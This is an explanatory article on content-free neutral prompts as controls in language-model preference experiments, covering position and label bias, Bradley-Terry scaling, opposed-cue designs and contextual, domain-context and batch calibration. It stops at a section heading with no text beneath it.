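# Content-free neutral prompts as controls in preference experiments on language models

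## What is a preference experiment on a language model, and what counts as a neutral prompt?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), produces one, and repeats. In a preference experiment, researchers present the model with options many times, such as two countries, two investments or two chores, and infer a preference from its choices or from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Neither answer is correct, so the only evidence of a preference is the pattern of choices.

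A model's choice depends on the whole prompt, not only on the options. An unrelated paragraph before the question can change the answer. Experimenters therefore look for a control condition in which the surrounding text favors neither option. A neutral context is any context meant to do this, including the bare prompt with no added text. A content-free context is narrower: it fills the place of a context but carries no information bearing on the options. It becomes a registered context when the experimenters fix and record its exact wording and its role in the analysis before they collect data. The registered content-free context largely combines existing practices, with placeholder inputs from research on text classification, no-context baselines from studies of how context sways models, and advance registration from the experimental sciences.

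Researchers study what language models prefer for several reasons. Some want to detect bias. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, re-examined an audit that used 20.3 million pairwise questions about places and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini consistently favored the Global North. Safety researchers want to know which values a system has picked up, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility scales to models' choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, say that preferences may also support claims about the welfare of AI systems. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, study preferences because someone who hands an investment decision to a model also accepts its attitude to risk. All twelve models they tested were risk averse, to differing degrees.

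### One trial from start to finish

Wang and colleagues gave twenty models a choice of chores and had them carry out the one they chose. Some chores were tedious, such as converting Fahrenheit temperatures to Celsius. Others were creative, such as writing one-sentence metaphors for abstract nouns. Each of those trials offered a shorter and a longer list of the same chore. Suppose instead that an experimenter sets the two kinds against each other, in an imaginary experiment whose results below are invented. One trial might read:

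> [context]
>
> Which of these two tasks would you rather do?
>
> (A) Convert twenty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
>
> (B) Write four one-sentence metaphors for abstract nouns.
>
> Answer only with (A) or (B).

The numbers are deliberately unequal because a metaphor takes more words than a conversion. Without some matching for length, the model might choose a task just because it is shorter.

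The experimental manipulation happens in the context slot. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, put a passage there in a separate message, under the line "Read the following external document", and sent the task in the next message. In their NoContext condition, they deleted the passage's message and changed nothing else. They also used six trial formats, which combined two label styles, "A" and "(A)", with three treatments of the answer instruction, and ran each format with the options in both orders.

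An experimenter can measure the model's choice in two ways. The first is to run the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt for their main comparison, which gave 120 choices per task in each condition. The second is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer labels. If "(A)" has a probability of 0.12 and "(B)" has 0.48, dividing each by their sum gives a 20% preference for the conversions and 80% for the metaphors. One reading of the probabilities replaces many samples, but it requires access to the model's internal scores. Buchanan and Foster used those scores for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and resorted to repeated sampling for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

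In the example, the division hides the 0.40 of the probability that went to continuations that were neither label, perhaps a refusal or the start of an explanation. Buchanan and Foster measure the share that goes to the permitted labels and call it a completeness index. A low value means that a figure like the 80% describes only part of what the model would have written.

Some studies ask for more than an immediate label. Trhlik and colleagues let models reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. Wang and colleagues asked for the choice on the first line and the completed task below it, so they describe the preferences as revealed rather than stated. The question format, response format and scoring rule together make up the instrument, and a preference score depends on the instrument as well as the model.

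### From pairwise choices to a scale

Experimenters favor pairs because, as Trhlik and colleagues note, models struggle to apply an absolute rating scale consistently. The price is that someone then has to turn a heap of pairwise results into a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option *i* a score β and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

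Only differences between scores matter. Equal scores mean an even split, and the wider the gap, the more lopsided the choice.

Suppose the example has a third chore, sorting twenty words into alphabetical order, and the model picks metaphors over conversions in 80% of trials (odds of 4 to 1) and conversions over sorting in 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). The score gaps are the logarithms of those odds, 1.39 and 0.41. With sorting set at zero, conversions score 0.41 and metaphors about 1.79. Metaphors should then beat sorting at 6 to 1, or in 86% of trials. If the experimental result is close to that, a single scale describes all three chores. If sorting beats metaphors, the choices form a cycle and no set of scores can reproduce them. Wang and colleagues multiply the scores by 400/ln 10 to get Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, which would put sorting at 0, conversions at 70 and metaphors at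 311.

Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian model, an older, related model that treats the utility of each option as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The option with the higher draw is chosen. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is therefore the standard normal cumulative distribution function applied to the mean of *x* minus the mean of *y*, divided by the square root of the summed variances. With equal variances, the model also predicts an 86% chance of choosing metaphors over sorting. Allowing the variances to differ matters when choices about one option are much noisier than choices about the rest.

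A good fit shows that a model's choices are consistent, but not what they are based on. If a model always picked the option with the longer description, its choices would contain no cycles and would fit a scale perfectly, but the scale would measure description length rather than preferences among chores.

### Three things a choice can reflect

When the model picks the metaphors, the experimenter wants to conclude that it has a semantic preference, a tendency to choose an option for its meaning rather than its position, label, surface form or surrounding text. To conclude this, the experimenter has to rule out two other explanations.

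A contextual cue is anything in the prompt outside the options that pushes the choice toward one of them, even if it mentions neither. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, an arts centre has a new folding sequence for greeting cards, and the model chooses between trying it on ten sets first and using it on all eighty. A passage before the question summarised records from places such as workshops and repair depots. One version described defects that emerged late in a production run, the other described steady performance, and neither mentioned greeting cards. Across the full set of such tasks, the eight models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time without any passage. Accounts of failure lowered that rate by about 25 percentage points, and accounts of success raised it by about the same amount.

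Response bias is a tendency to give a certain answer, such as the first option or "yes", regardless of the content of the options. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between pairs of common first names, presenting every pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name 82% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 52% of the time. Wang and colleagues found still larger effects. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two occupational tasks, position alone favored the first at odds of 257 to 1. The bias can also vary by task within a single model. Mistral Large leaned toward the second option when it chose between questions to answer, but strongly toward the first when it chose between occupational tasks. An experimenter therefore has to measure response bias with the same instrument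 used to measure the preference.

Counterbalancing is the standard way to separate position and label effects from content. Experimenters present each pair in both orders and with labels swapped. Suppose the model picks the metaphors in 90% of trials when they come first and in 50% when they come second. Adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Wang and colleagues do, splits these results into a content gap and a position effect of equal size (1.10 each in log-odds). Without the position effect, the model would choose the metaphors 75% of the time. The plain average of the two orders is slightly lower, at 70%, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less near 100% than near 50%.

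Some effects don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In Blumer and colleagues' data, names that begin with a vowel won up to 76% of their comparisons. This effect comes from the name's surface form, which is the same in every order and context, so neither counterbalancing nor a neutral context can remove it.

### Kinds of neutral prompt

Researchers have used "neutral" for quite different pieces of text. Here is how each kind might fill the context slot in the example.

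| Kind | Text ahead of the question |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | (none) |
| Placeholder string | N/A |
| Off-topic filler | Bookbinders sew folded sheets together before they attach the cover. |
| On-topic neutral text | Many thermometers show both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Metaphors occur in poetry and in everyday speech. |
| Framing sentence with its cue removed | "A colleague has sent you these two tasks", in place of "A colleague who finds conversions dull has sent you these two tasks" |

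The most common baseline is the bare prompt. Trhlik and colleagues' neutral condition is just the elicitation question, without the framing they add in other conditions, such as writing a news article. Zheng and colleagues' NoContext condition, however, kept a standing instruction that began "You are completing a controlled evaluation task", so the two baselines are different prompts despite their similar names.

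Placeholder strings come from work on classification, where "N/A" replaces the text to be labeled. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reported that the choice of placeholder affects accuracy, although many choices work well. *Batch Calibration* (2023) objected that in a template that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the two "N/A" entries match, which biases the model toward saying that one follows from the other. A string of random words, such as "that What old rubisco's the did Which?", is an alternative. Whether either kind of string is free of content depends on the template around it.

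Off-topic filler reads like ordinary prose. Zheng and colleagues took theirs from Reddit posts on subjects such as baking, embroidery and astronomy. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a fixed 47-token passage that begins "This is additional background text used to increase the length of the input". They then wrote that it contains no information relevant to the question or the answer choices, and that its sole purpose is to vary the length "without affecting the decision process". They repeated the passage between 5 and 160 times, adding up to 7,520 tokens, to test whether length alone reduces accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

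The passage is a useful example because it is plainly innocuous but not empty. It contains nothing about the options, as the definition of a content-free context requires, but it does refer to a question, answer choices and a decision, and it amounts to a request to be ignored. Accuracy also changed. On a medical diagnosis task, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.5 points on average across the lengths. Phi-4-mini lost 3.6 on the same task and gained 6.4 on HotpotQA, a test of finding relevant passages, while Qwen3-30B barely changed on HotpotQA. With 200 questions per task, the smaller shifts could be noise. These are also changes in accuracy on questions with a right answer, so they don't directly measure how the passage would affect a choice between conversions and metaphors.

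On-topic neutral text is about the subject of the choice but takes no side. For a decision between buying and renting a home, Zheng and colleagues used a post that defines housing terms and concludes, "Basically, apartment you rent, condominium you buy." Researchers use such text to try to separate the effect of raising a subject from the effect of arguing about it. The text is not content-free, and its neutrality depends on the judgment of whoever selected it.

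A neutral prompt should remove the cue from a framing sentence and keep the grammar and setting, but in practice more tends to change. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of which internal components respond to moral content, examined controls that end in phrases like "is typically" instead of "is morally". Those controls also had different answer words and described things or situations, such as the weather, rather than someone's conduct. Because of these three differences, the study's pilot could not show which one produced the gap it found.

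Telling a model to be neutral, or that a user has no preference, differs from giving it a content-free prompt, because the statement is itself content that the model may or may not act on. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) added "you should be neutral" to prompts that told a model which company's system it was, and found very limited evidence that this reduced the self-preference bias. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate users and stated that "The user has no consistent leaning in color saturation". When they switched the user's appetite for risk, choices that should have stayed the same still shifted in 38% to 76% of test cases, depending on the model.

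Ren and colleagues also point out that a neutral context need not produce a 50/50 split, which applies to every row of the table. A model with a real preference for metaphors should keep choosing them under a neutral context, so how evenly its choices split doesn't show whether the context worked.

Registering the neutral context before the experiment prevents the experimenter from choosing it based on the results. Without registration, an experimenter could try "N/A", then the sentence about bookbinders, then a colleague's message, and afterwards call neutral whichever gave the expected result. For the bookbinder example, the record would include the exact sentence, its place before the question, and whether it serves as the baseline for comparing other conditions or only as a check on the bare prompt.

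## What does a content-free context let an experimenter conclude?

An experimenter can measure the effect of a context, such as a colleague's opinion, by comparing the model's choices under it with the model's choices under a neutral context. The experimenter can also treat the choices under the neutral context as the model's own preference between the options. Both uses can draw on the same data, but the second requires an assumption that the first does not.

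### Preference plus push

Take two options, A and B, and average the log-odds over both presentation orders so that position drops out. The log-odds of choosing A over B in context *c* are then

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)} = s + k(c)$$

Here *s* is the semantic preference, positive if the model favors A, and *k(c)* is the effect of the context, positive if the context moves the model toward A. *s* doesn't vary with *c*, because the options mean the same thing in every context. But *s* also includes any other effect tied to an option, such as the advantage that Blumer and colleagues found for names beginning with a vowel, so the experimenter has to deal with surface form separately.

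The formula assumes that a given cue always multiplies the odds of choosing A by the same factor. A cue that raises the choice of A from 60% to 70% raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.56. Where the model already chooses A 90% of the time, the same cue should raise the odds from 9 to 14, which means the model would choose A 93% of the time. An experimenter can test the assumption by adding one cue to several pairs that differ in how often the model chooses A without it.

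Suppose the model chooses A in 70% of trials under a cue for A, 60% under neutral text and 45% under a cue for B. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.85, 0.41 and −0.20.

### Neutral text as a baseline

To find the effect of a cue, the experimenter subtracts the log-odds under the neutral context *n* from the log-odds under the cue:

$$[s + k(c)] - [s + k(n)] = k(c) - k(n)$$

The model's preference between the options cancels out, leaving an effect of 0.44 for the cue for A and −0.61 for the cue for B.

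These effects are relative to the neutral text. If that text itself pushes toward A by 0.30, the cue for A pushes by 0.74 in total, 0.44 more than the neutral text. The relative figure is often the useful one. If the neutral text matches the cue in length, position and tone, subtracting its effect removes any push that comes from those features. With a bare prompt as the baseline, their effects stay in the difference, and the experimenter may attribute them to the cue's content. This is the main reason to fill the context slot rather than leave it empty.

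*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) used a neutral condition in this way, though with ratings instead of choices. Four models had to submit data to a validator that rejected every submission. With each action, they rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half the main runs, the model could also call a tool described as a way to reset its internal state if it noticed "strain or resistance". In the other half, it could call a tool that checked the system's status. Neither tool made the task easier.

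After a model used the relief tool, its next rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. After the status tool, the drop ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.57 for Grok 4. Grok 4's ratings fell by 1.38 after the relief tool, so the status tool, which promised no relief, was followed by a drop about two-fifths as large. Pooled over the four models, the relief wording accounted for an extra drop of 0.87 points.

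One weakness of this control is that the models decided when to call each tool. If they called a tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would tend to fall afterwards anyway. The subtraction removes this fall only if the models called both tools at similar moments. Grok 4 used the relief tool for 32% of its calls and the status tool for 10%, so it may have called them at different moments. The zero for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on only ten uses of the status tool. The status tool also wasn't content-free, because it replied that all services were running normally, which is mildly reassuring in the middle of a failing task. If that reply lowered the ratings, the comparison understates the effect of the relief wording.

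Szeider also replaced one part of the relief tool at a time. When the tool kept its relief description but returned a neutral reply, ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description was enough to produce the effect.

Neutral text can replace an instruction too. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a teammate from one of two groups of animals. The models read 26 statements about one group and 13 about the other. Nine of every 13 statements were favorable in both groups, so the proportions gave no reason to prefer either. Nine models nevertheless chose the smaller group only 15% of the time on average. In three open-weight models, a reminder to judge by proportions raised that figure by 8 to 22 percentage points.

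The reminder also lengthened the prompt and added instructions, so Mai and colleagues wrote a placeholder of roughly the same length. It asked the model to consider both groups and to give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. They compared how the two texts affected features inside the models, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to a topic or function. The placeholder produced smaller or less consistent changes. However, they report no choice rates under the placeholder, so the gain of 8 to 22 points compares the reminder with no reminder at all. Some of that gain could come from the extra length or from the request for a careful answer. Asking the model to "consider both groups" might even help the smaller group by itself.

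Subtraction also combines the sampling error of two conditions. With 100 trials in each, the effect of 0.44 in the worked example has a standard error of 0.30 and could easily be due to chance. The standard error falls to 0.15 with 400 trials in each.

A model's choices under a neutral context are a poor guide to how it responds to other contexts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas, using a base version and versions that added one of three kinds of context. Nearly all the models changed their answers significantly when context was added. Models whose base answers resembled people's did not necessarily shift as people did.

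### Neutral text as a measure of the preference

The experimenter can read the 60% as the model's preference for A only by assuming that *k(n)* = 0. The three percentages can't support this assumption, because adding any number to *s* and subtracting it from every *k* leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Each row of this table gives the same 70%, 60% and 45%, apart from rounding.

| Assumption | *s* | Push of neutral text | Push of cue for A | Push of cue for B | Choice of A with no push |
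|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text has no push | 0.41 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.61 | 60% |
| Model has no preference | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 50% |
| Model prefers B | −0.40 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Cues are equal and opposite | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 58% |

If the model has no preference, the 60% comes entirely from the neutral text. The data are even consistent with a preference for B. If *s* is −0.40, as in the table, the cue for B must push slightly toward A, but if the preference is weaker, such as *s* = −0.10, both cues push in their intended directions. More trials would estimate the 60% more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities.

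An experimenter can avoid the problem by defining the bare prompt's push as zero. The preference is then the log-odds under the bare prompt. This definition is consistent, but it ties the preference to one prompt, and a bare question may contain cues of its own.

A less drastic approach is to calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be for the 60% to arise without any preference for A. The neutral text would need a push of at least 0.41. If other evidence limits its push to 0.20 in either direction, then *s* lies between 0.21 and 0.61, and without any push the model would choose A between 55% and 65% of the time. A 90% choice rate is much stronger evidence of a preference, because the neutral text would need a push of 2.20 to produce it alone.

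Mai and colleagues tested choices in their animal task, and in a similar task about investing in one of two companies, against an assumed neutral rate of 50%, which turned out to be inaccurate. When they gave both groups or companies the same number of statements and the same favorable share, four models chose the option that had originally had fewer statements in 37% to 64% of trials, depending on the model and the task.

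Most of these departures were small, but one changes how a result should be interpreted. In the original investment task, Llama 3 8B chose the smaller company 48% of the time, which looks like no effect if the baseline is assumed to be 50%. Compared with the measured baseline of 64%, it is a fall of 16 points, or 0.66 in log-odds. With about 100 answers in each condition, that fall is a little over twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive but not firm. The check altered the statements about the options, not the surrounding text, but measuring a baseline with a neutral context can likewise reveal an effect that would be missed by assuming 50%.

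Using many neutral texts solves part of the problem. Write the push of neutral text *i* as

$$k(n_i) = m + e_i$$

where *m* is the lean that all the texts share and the *e* terms are individual leans that average out to zero. The mean log-odds over *N* texts are *s* + *m* plus the mean of the individual leans. If the texts are independent, that last part shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Individual leans with a standard deviation of 0.30 would leave an error of about 0.06 after 25 texts. The shared lean would not shrink at all.

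In the chores example, sentences about bookbinding, baking and astronomy might each affect the choice between conversions and metaphors differently. But they are all English prose, which could conceivably make a writing task more attractive than arithmetic. If so, averaging over a thousand such sentences would give a precise estimate that still included this bias. To detect it, the experimenter would have to include neutral texts that aren't prose, such as a list of train times.

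### Comparing two opposed cues

An experimenter who only wants to know whether a cue's direction matters doesn't need neutral text. Subtracting the log-odds under the cue for B from the log-odds under the cue for A gives 0.85 − (−0.20) = 1.05. This cancels the preference and any effect the two cues share, such as an effect of their length. The difference is also easier to detect, because with 100 trials per condition it is about 3.5 times its standard error, whereas the cue for A differed from the neutral text by only 1.5 standard errors.

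Another estimate of the preference is the midpoint between the results under the two cues, which is 0.32 in the worked example, or a 58% choice of A. It equals *s* only if the cues shift choices equally in opposite directions, so it depends on an assumption about the cues instead of one about neutral text. Zheng and colleagues' accounts of success and failure came close to meeting this condition, with shifts of about 25 points on either side of the rate without a passage.

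Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, combined opposed cues with a baseline, and their results show what opposed cues miss without one. In the triage task, models chose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differed in age, wealth, gender, nationality or handedness. The models made each choice without a cue, with a cue toward one group, and with the same cue toward the other. One cue was a user's statement that "I personally would prefer to save" a named group. Others cited a survey or gave three examples of earlier choices.

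On average, the cues shifted choice rates by 15.0 points in the triage task, 17.7 points in a test of social bias and 12.3 points in a set of everyday dilemmas. Repeating the baseline unchanged shifted them by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points.

GPT-5.2 chose to save the young in 57% of trials at baseline, 90% when the user stated a preference for saving the young, and 70% when the user stated a preference for saving the old. Without the baseline, an experimenter would see a 20-point gap in the expected direction and conclude that the model partly defers to the user. The baseline shows that both statements made the model favor the young more. In log-odds, the midpoint between the results for the two statements is 1.21 above the baseline, and each result is 0.66 from the midpoint, so the shift common to both statements is nearly twice as large as the shift that depends on which preference the user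 states. The same pattern appeared in all ten rewordings of the statement that Blandfort and colleagues tried, including one in capitals and one with typing errors.

The two estimates of the preference also differ here. The midpoint of the cues implies that the model would save the young 82% of the time, compared with 57% under the bare prompt.

Blandfort and colleagues call it a backfire when a cue moves the model away from the group that the cue favors. Among the statistically significant effects in the triage task, 17.7% were backfires. Another backfire occurred in a small pilot in which GPT-5.2 set priorities in an emergency department. The model put patients from a private ambulance ahead of patients who had walked from a bus terminal in 53% of trials. When the prompt stated that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance patients first, the rate fell to 12%. When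 the chief preferred to treat the patients from the bus terminal first, it fell to 19%. The rates under the two opposed cues differ by only seven points, although each is more than thirty points below 53%.

Their baseline was a bare prompt, so it can't show why the cues shifted the rate in the same direction. The model may have reacted against favoritism, or any extra sentence about the chief might have had the same effect. A content-free sentence in the same place, perhaps about the chief's plans for the staff rota, would help distinguish these explanations. If it also lowered the rate to around 15%, the preference expressed in the cues could not be the cause. In the main triage task, Blandfort and colleagues ran a related check with irrelevant statements about the groups, such as which one listens to more jazz. In most cases, these statements had less than half the effect of the real cues.

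The choice of baseline matters even more for asymmetry, which Blandfort and colleagues define as the shift toward B under a cue for B minus the shift toward A under a cue for A. In terms of the formula, this is

$$2k(n) - k(c_A) - k(c_B)$$

where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the opposed cues. The preference cancels, but the push of the baseline counts twice. In the worked example, the cue for B has a somewhat larger effect than the cue for A. A neutral text that pushed toward A by just 0.08 would account for the whole difference.

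Blandfort and colleagues found significant asymmetry in 44.4% of the triage conditions where the baseline was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They take this as evidence of a sensitivity that a baseline score alone would miss. That is reasonable, because the model responded unequally to matched cues. But the even split could also come from a preference for one group cancelling out a push toward the other. A model could also reach 50% in this task by always saving the larger group, because each group was the larger one equally often.

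### When the push depends on the options

The same context can shift the log-odds of a choice by a different amount for each pair of options. A sentence about thermometers might favor conversions over metaphors and have no effect on a choice between metaphors and sorting words. In a study that ranks many options, the shift can't be the same for every pair unless it is zero. Whatever a context adds to the log-odds of choosing conversions over metaphors, it must subtract from the log-odds of choosing metaphors over conversions, so a single value for all pairs would have to equal its own negative.

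The effect of a user's stated preference on GPT-5.2 depended on which group the user preferred, so no single number describes it. With reasoning turned off, a preference for saving men raised the share of choices that saved women from 50% to 62%, while a preference for saving women raised it only to 52%. When the choice was between Americans and Nigerians, a preference for Nigerians raised their share from 51% to 63%, and a preference for Americans had almost no effect.

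The baseline method still works if the experimenter presents the neutral text with every pair and subtracts each pair's own baseline. The average effect then describes the mix of pairs in the study, and a different mix could give a different average.

Pooling the percentages before subtracting creates a separate error, which can make a cue's push look smaller than it is. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 2 in one pair and −2 in another. The choice rates are then 88% and 12%, which average 50%. A cue that adds 1 to the log-odds in both pairs raises the rates to 95% and 27%, which average 61%. The log-odds of that average are 0.45, less than half of the actual push. The triage percentages for GPT-5.2 pool a hundred combinations of group sizes, so the shared push of 1.21 is probably an underestimate.

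A push that depends on the options does more damage when the experimenter uses the neutral text to measure preferences. On the scale for the three chores, sorting scored 0, conversions 0.41 and metaphors 1.79. If a sentence about bookbinding, which involves putting folded sheets in a fixed order, added 0.60 to the score for sorting and nothing to the others, sorting would overtake conversions. The Bradley-Terry model would fit the choices as well as before, because a push toward an option affects its score in the same way as a preference for it. The experimenter could find the mistake by repeating the whole ranking with a different neutral text and seeing sorting drop back to last place.

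## How were content-free inputs first used to correct for bias, and does the method carry over to preferences?

Language-model researchers first used content-free inputs to make classifiers more accurate. In 2021, *Calibrate Before Use* introduced contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias by asking it to classify an input with no content. A preference experiment can use the same placeholder text, but applying the method's correction is riskier because it assumes that an unbiased model would be evenly split between the options.

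### Contextual calibration, step by step

The method addresses a problem with few-shot prompts, in which a few worked examples come before the item to classify. One such prompt labels "Subpar acting" as negative and "Beautiful film" as positive, then gives a new review for the model to label. OpenAI's GPT-3 was sensitive to features of these prompts unrelated to the item being classified. Reordering four examples could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. The model favored labels that appeared often among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

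Contextual calibration has four steps:

1. Keep the whole prompt, including the examples, but replace the new review with "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. Do the same with the word MASK in square brackets and with an empty string, and average the three results.
4. Divide the label probabilities for each real review by these averages, and choose the label with the highest result.

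As a formula, the corrected scores are

$$\mathbf{W}\hat{\mathbf{p}} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{W} = \text{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{cf})^{-1}, \quad \mathbf{b} = 0$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ lists the label probabilities for the real input and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{cf}$ lists the averages for the content-free inputs. The matrix **W** simply divides each label's probability by its content-free probability, so the content-free input itself gets the same score for every label.

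With the two-example prompt above, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive. Suppose the average over the three placeholders is also 61.8%, and a real review scores 55% positive. Dividing each score by its placeholder average gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the label changes to negative. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the scores are 43% and 57%. A review now needs an original score above 61.8%, rather than 50%, to be labeled positive. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 0.48 from 0.20, giving −0.28.

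The correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. On movie reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without it, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." On news topics, "the man." did slightly worse than "N/A". Every placeholder improved accuracy on both tasks, so the bias was large enough for even a crude estimate to help. But if the placeholders had all been equally free of content, their results should have been more similar.

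### Why "N/A" proved not to be content-free

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) compared different placeholders on GPT-J, an open-weight model. On three sets of reviews, correcting with "N/A" left the model tilted slightly toward positive labels, and a longer string of "N/A"s tilted it further. The method divides by the content-free score, so this tilt implies that the model had scored "N/A" as somewhat negative. Correcting with random English words produced no such tilt.

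Fei and colleagues also separated the longest and shortest texts in their datasets and found that long strings of random words gave better corrections for the long texts, while short strings worked better for the short ones. A three-character placeholder is therefore a poor substitute for a paragraph, even if it has no meaning to the model.

Vocabulary had the largest effect. In a task that asked whether tweets were hateful or neutral, GPT-J showed no preference for either label when given random English words. When given random words from the dataset's tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95. The words were in random order and came from both hateful and neutral tweets, so the model was responding to the dataset's general vocabulary. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. It appears only when the input contains words from the domain, so an ordinary placeholder can't reveal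 it.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, takes random words from the texts to be classified and builds 20 strings, each as long as the average text. It averages the model's label probabilities over these strings, then divides the label probabilities for each real text by that average, as before. Without worked examples, GPT-J's macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight, averaged 56.0 on three tweet datasets before calibration. Contextual calibration lowered the average to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9.

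Random words can also fail when a template has two slots. *Batch Calibration* tested both methods on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, where two "N/A"s look like a matching pair. The smaller of two Google models, PaLM 2-S, was right 81% of the time without correction. Contextual calibration cut this to 57%, and domain-context calibration to 66%. The random words may have failed because the model found accidental connections between them and the worked examples. The larger PaLM 2-L gained about five points from contextual calibration on the same task, so a placeholder's effect depends on the model as well as the template.

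### Using real inputs to estimate the bias

Batch calibration drops the placeholder altogether. It computes the model's average log-probability for each label over a batch of *M* real inputs, and subtracts that average from the score of every input:

$$\log P(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y \mid x_i, C)$$

Here *C* is the rest of the prompt, *x* is the input and *y* is a label. About ten inputs are enough for a good estimate. Over 13 tasks, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66% to 74%, whereas contextual calibration lowered it to 62%. Its weakness is that the average contains the true mix of labels as well as the bias, so if 80% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, batch calibration subtracts part of the signal.

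Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, deal with this by choosing the batch. They take 100 questions with known answers, balanced so that each answer is correct equally often, and subtract the average log-probabilities for that set. They then compare the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. Some of the results for the base version are below, with changes in percentage points.

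| Task | Accuracy before correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Reading comprehension (yes/no) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Textual entailment, SNLI (three answers) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Social science (four answers) | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Science and mathematics (four answers) | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

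No method performs best everywhere, and the comparison somewhat favors RBCorr because it is the only one that uses known answers. Contextual calibration seriously hurt results on the four-answer questions. On the science questions, the share of the model's answers that would have to change for A, B, C and D to appear equally often rose from about 15% before correction to about 52% after. The instruction-tuned version lost much less accuracy, at most 1.7 points on any four-answer set.

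On the entailment task, contextual calibration raised accuracy the most but hardly made the answers more even, while RBCorr made them much more even but raised accuracy less.

Bhatt and Ivanova also applied the correction from one setting to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Transfers succeeded only 10% of the time between prompt formats, 10% between models in the same family, and 22% between datasets with the same type of question. The 80% threshold is demanding, but the average transfer between models or prompt formats also left the answers slightly less even than with no correction. A bias measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the bias with another.

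Newer models still have biases of this kind. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the sentiment of texts on a numbered scale. When the numbering was reversed, between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings corresponded to a different sentiment. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and increased the share of changed ratings by 3.3 points.

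### Emptying the input or emptying the context

Contextual calibration removes the content of the input but keeps the instructions and worked examples, which classification researchers call the "context". A preference control keeps the options and removes the content of the context instead. This difference is easy to miss because the two methods are described in similar vocabulary.

| | Contextual calibration | Preference control |
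|---|---|---|
| Text removed or replaced | The item to classify | The passage before the question |
| Text kept | Instructions, worked examples and labels | The question and both options |
| Possible sources of a remaining lean | Response bias, and any content in the placeholder | Semantic preference, response bias, and any push from the neutral text |
| Meaning of an even split | The correction has reached its target | The model may have no preference, or opposing effects may cancel |

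Contextual calibration removes the review so that its meaning doesn't affect the estimate of response bias. A preference control is meant to show the effect of the options' meaning, so it has to leave that meaning in the prompt. In the experiment with the two chores, the chores correspond to the review, and the labels "(A)" and "(B)" correspond to "positive" and "negative". Applying contextual calibration to that experiment would therefore mean replacing both chores with "N/A", not replacing the colleague's message.

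### How the correction can erase a preference

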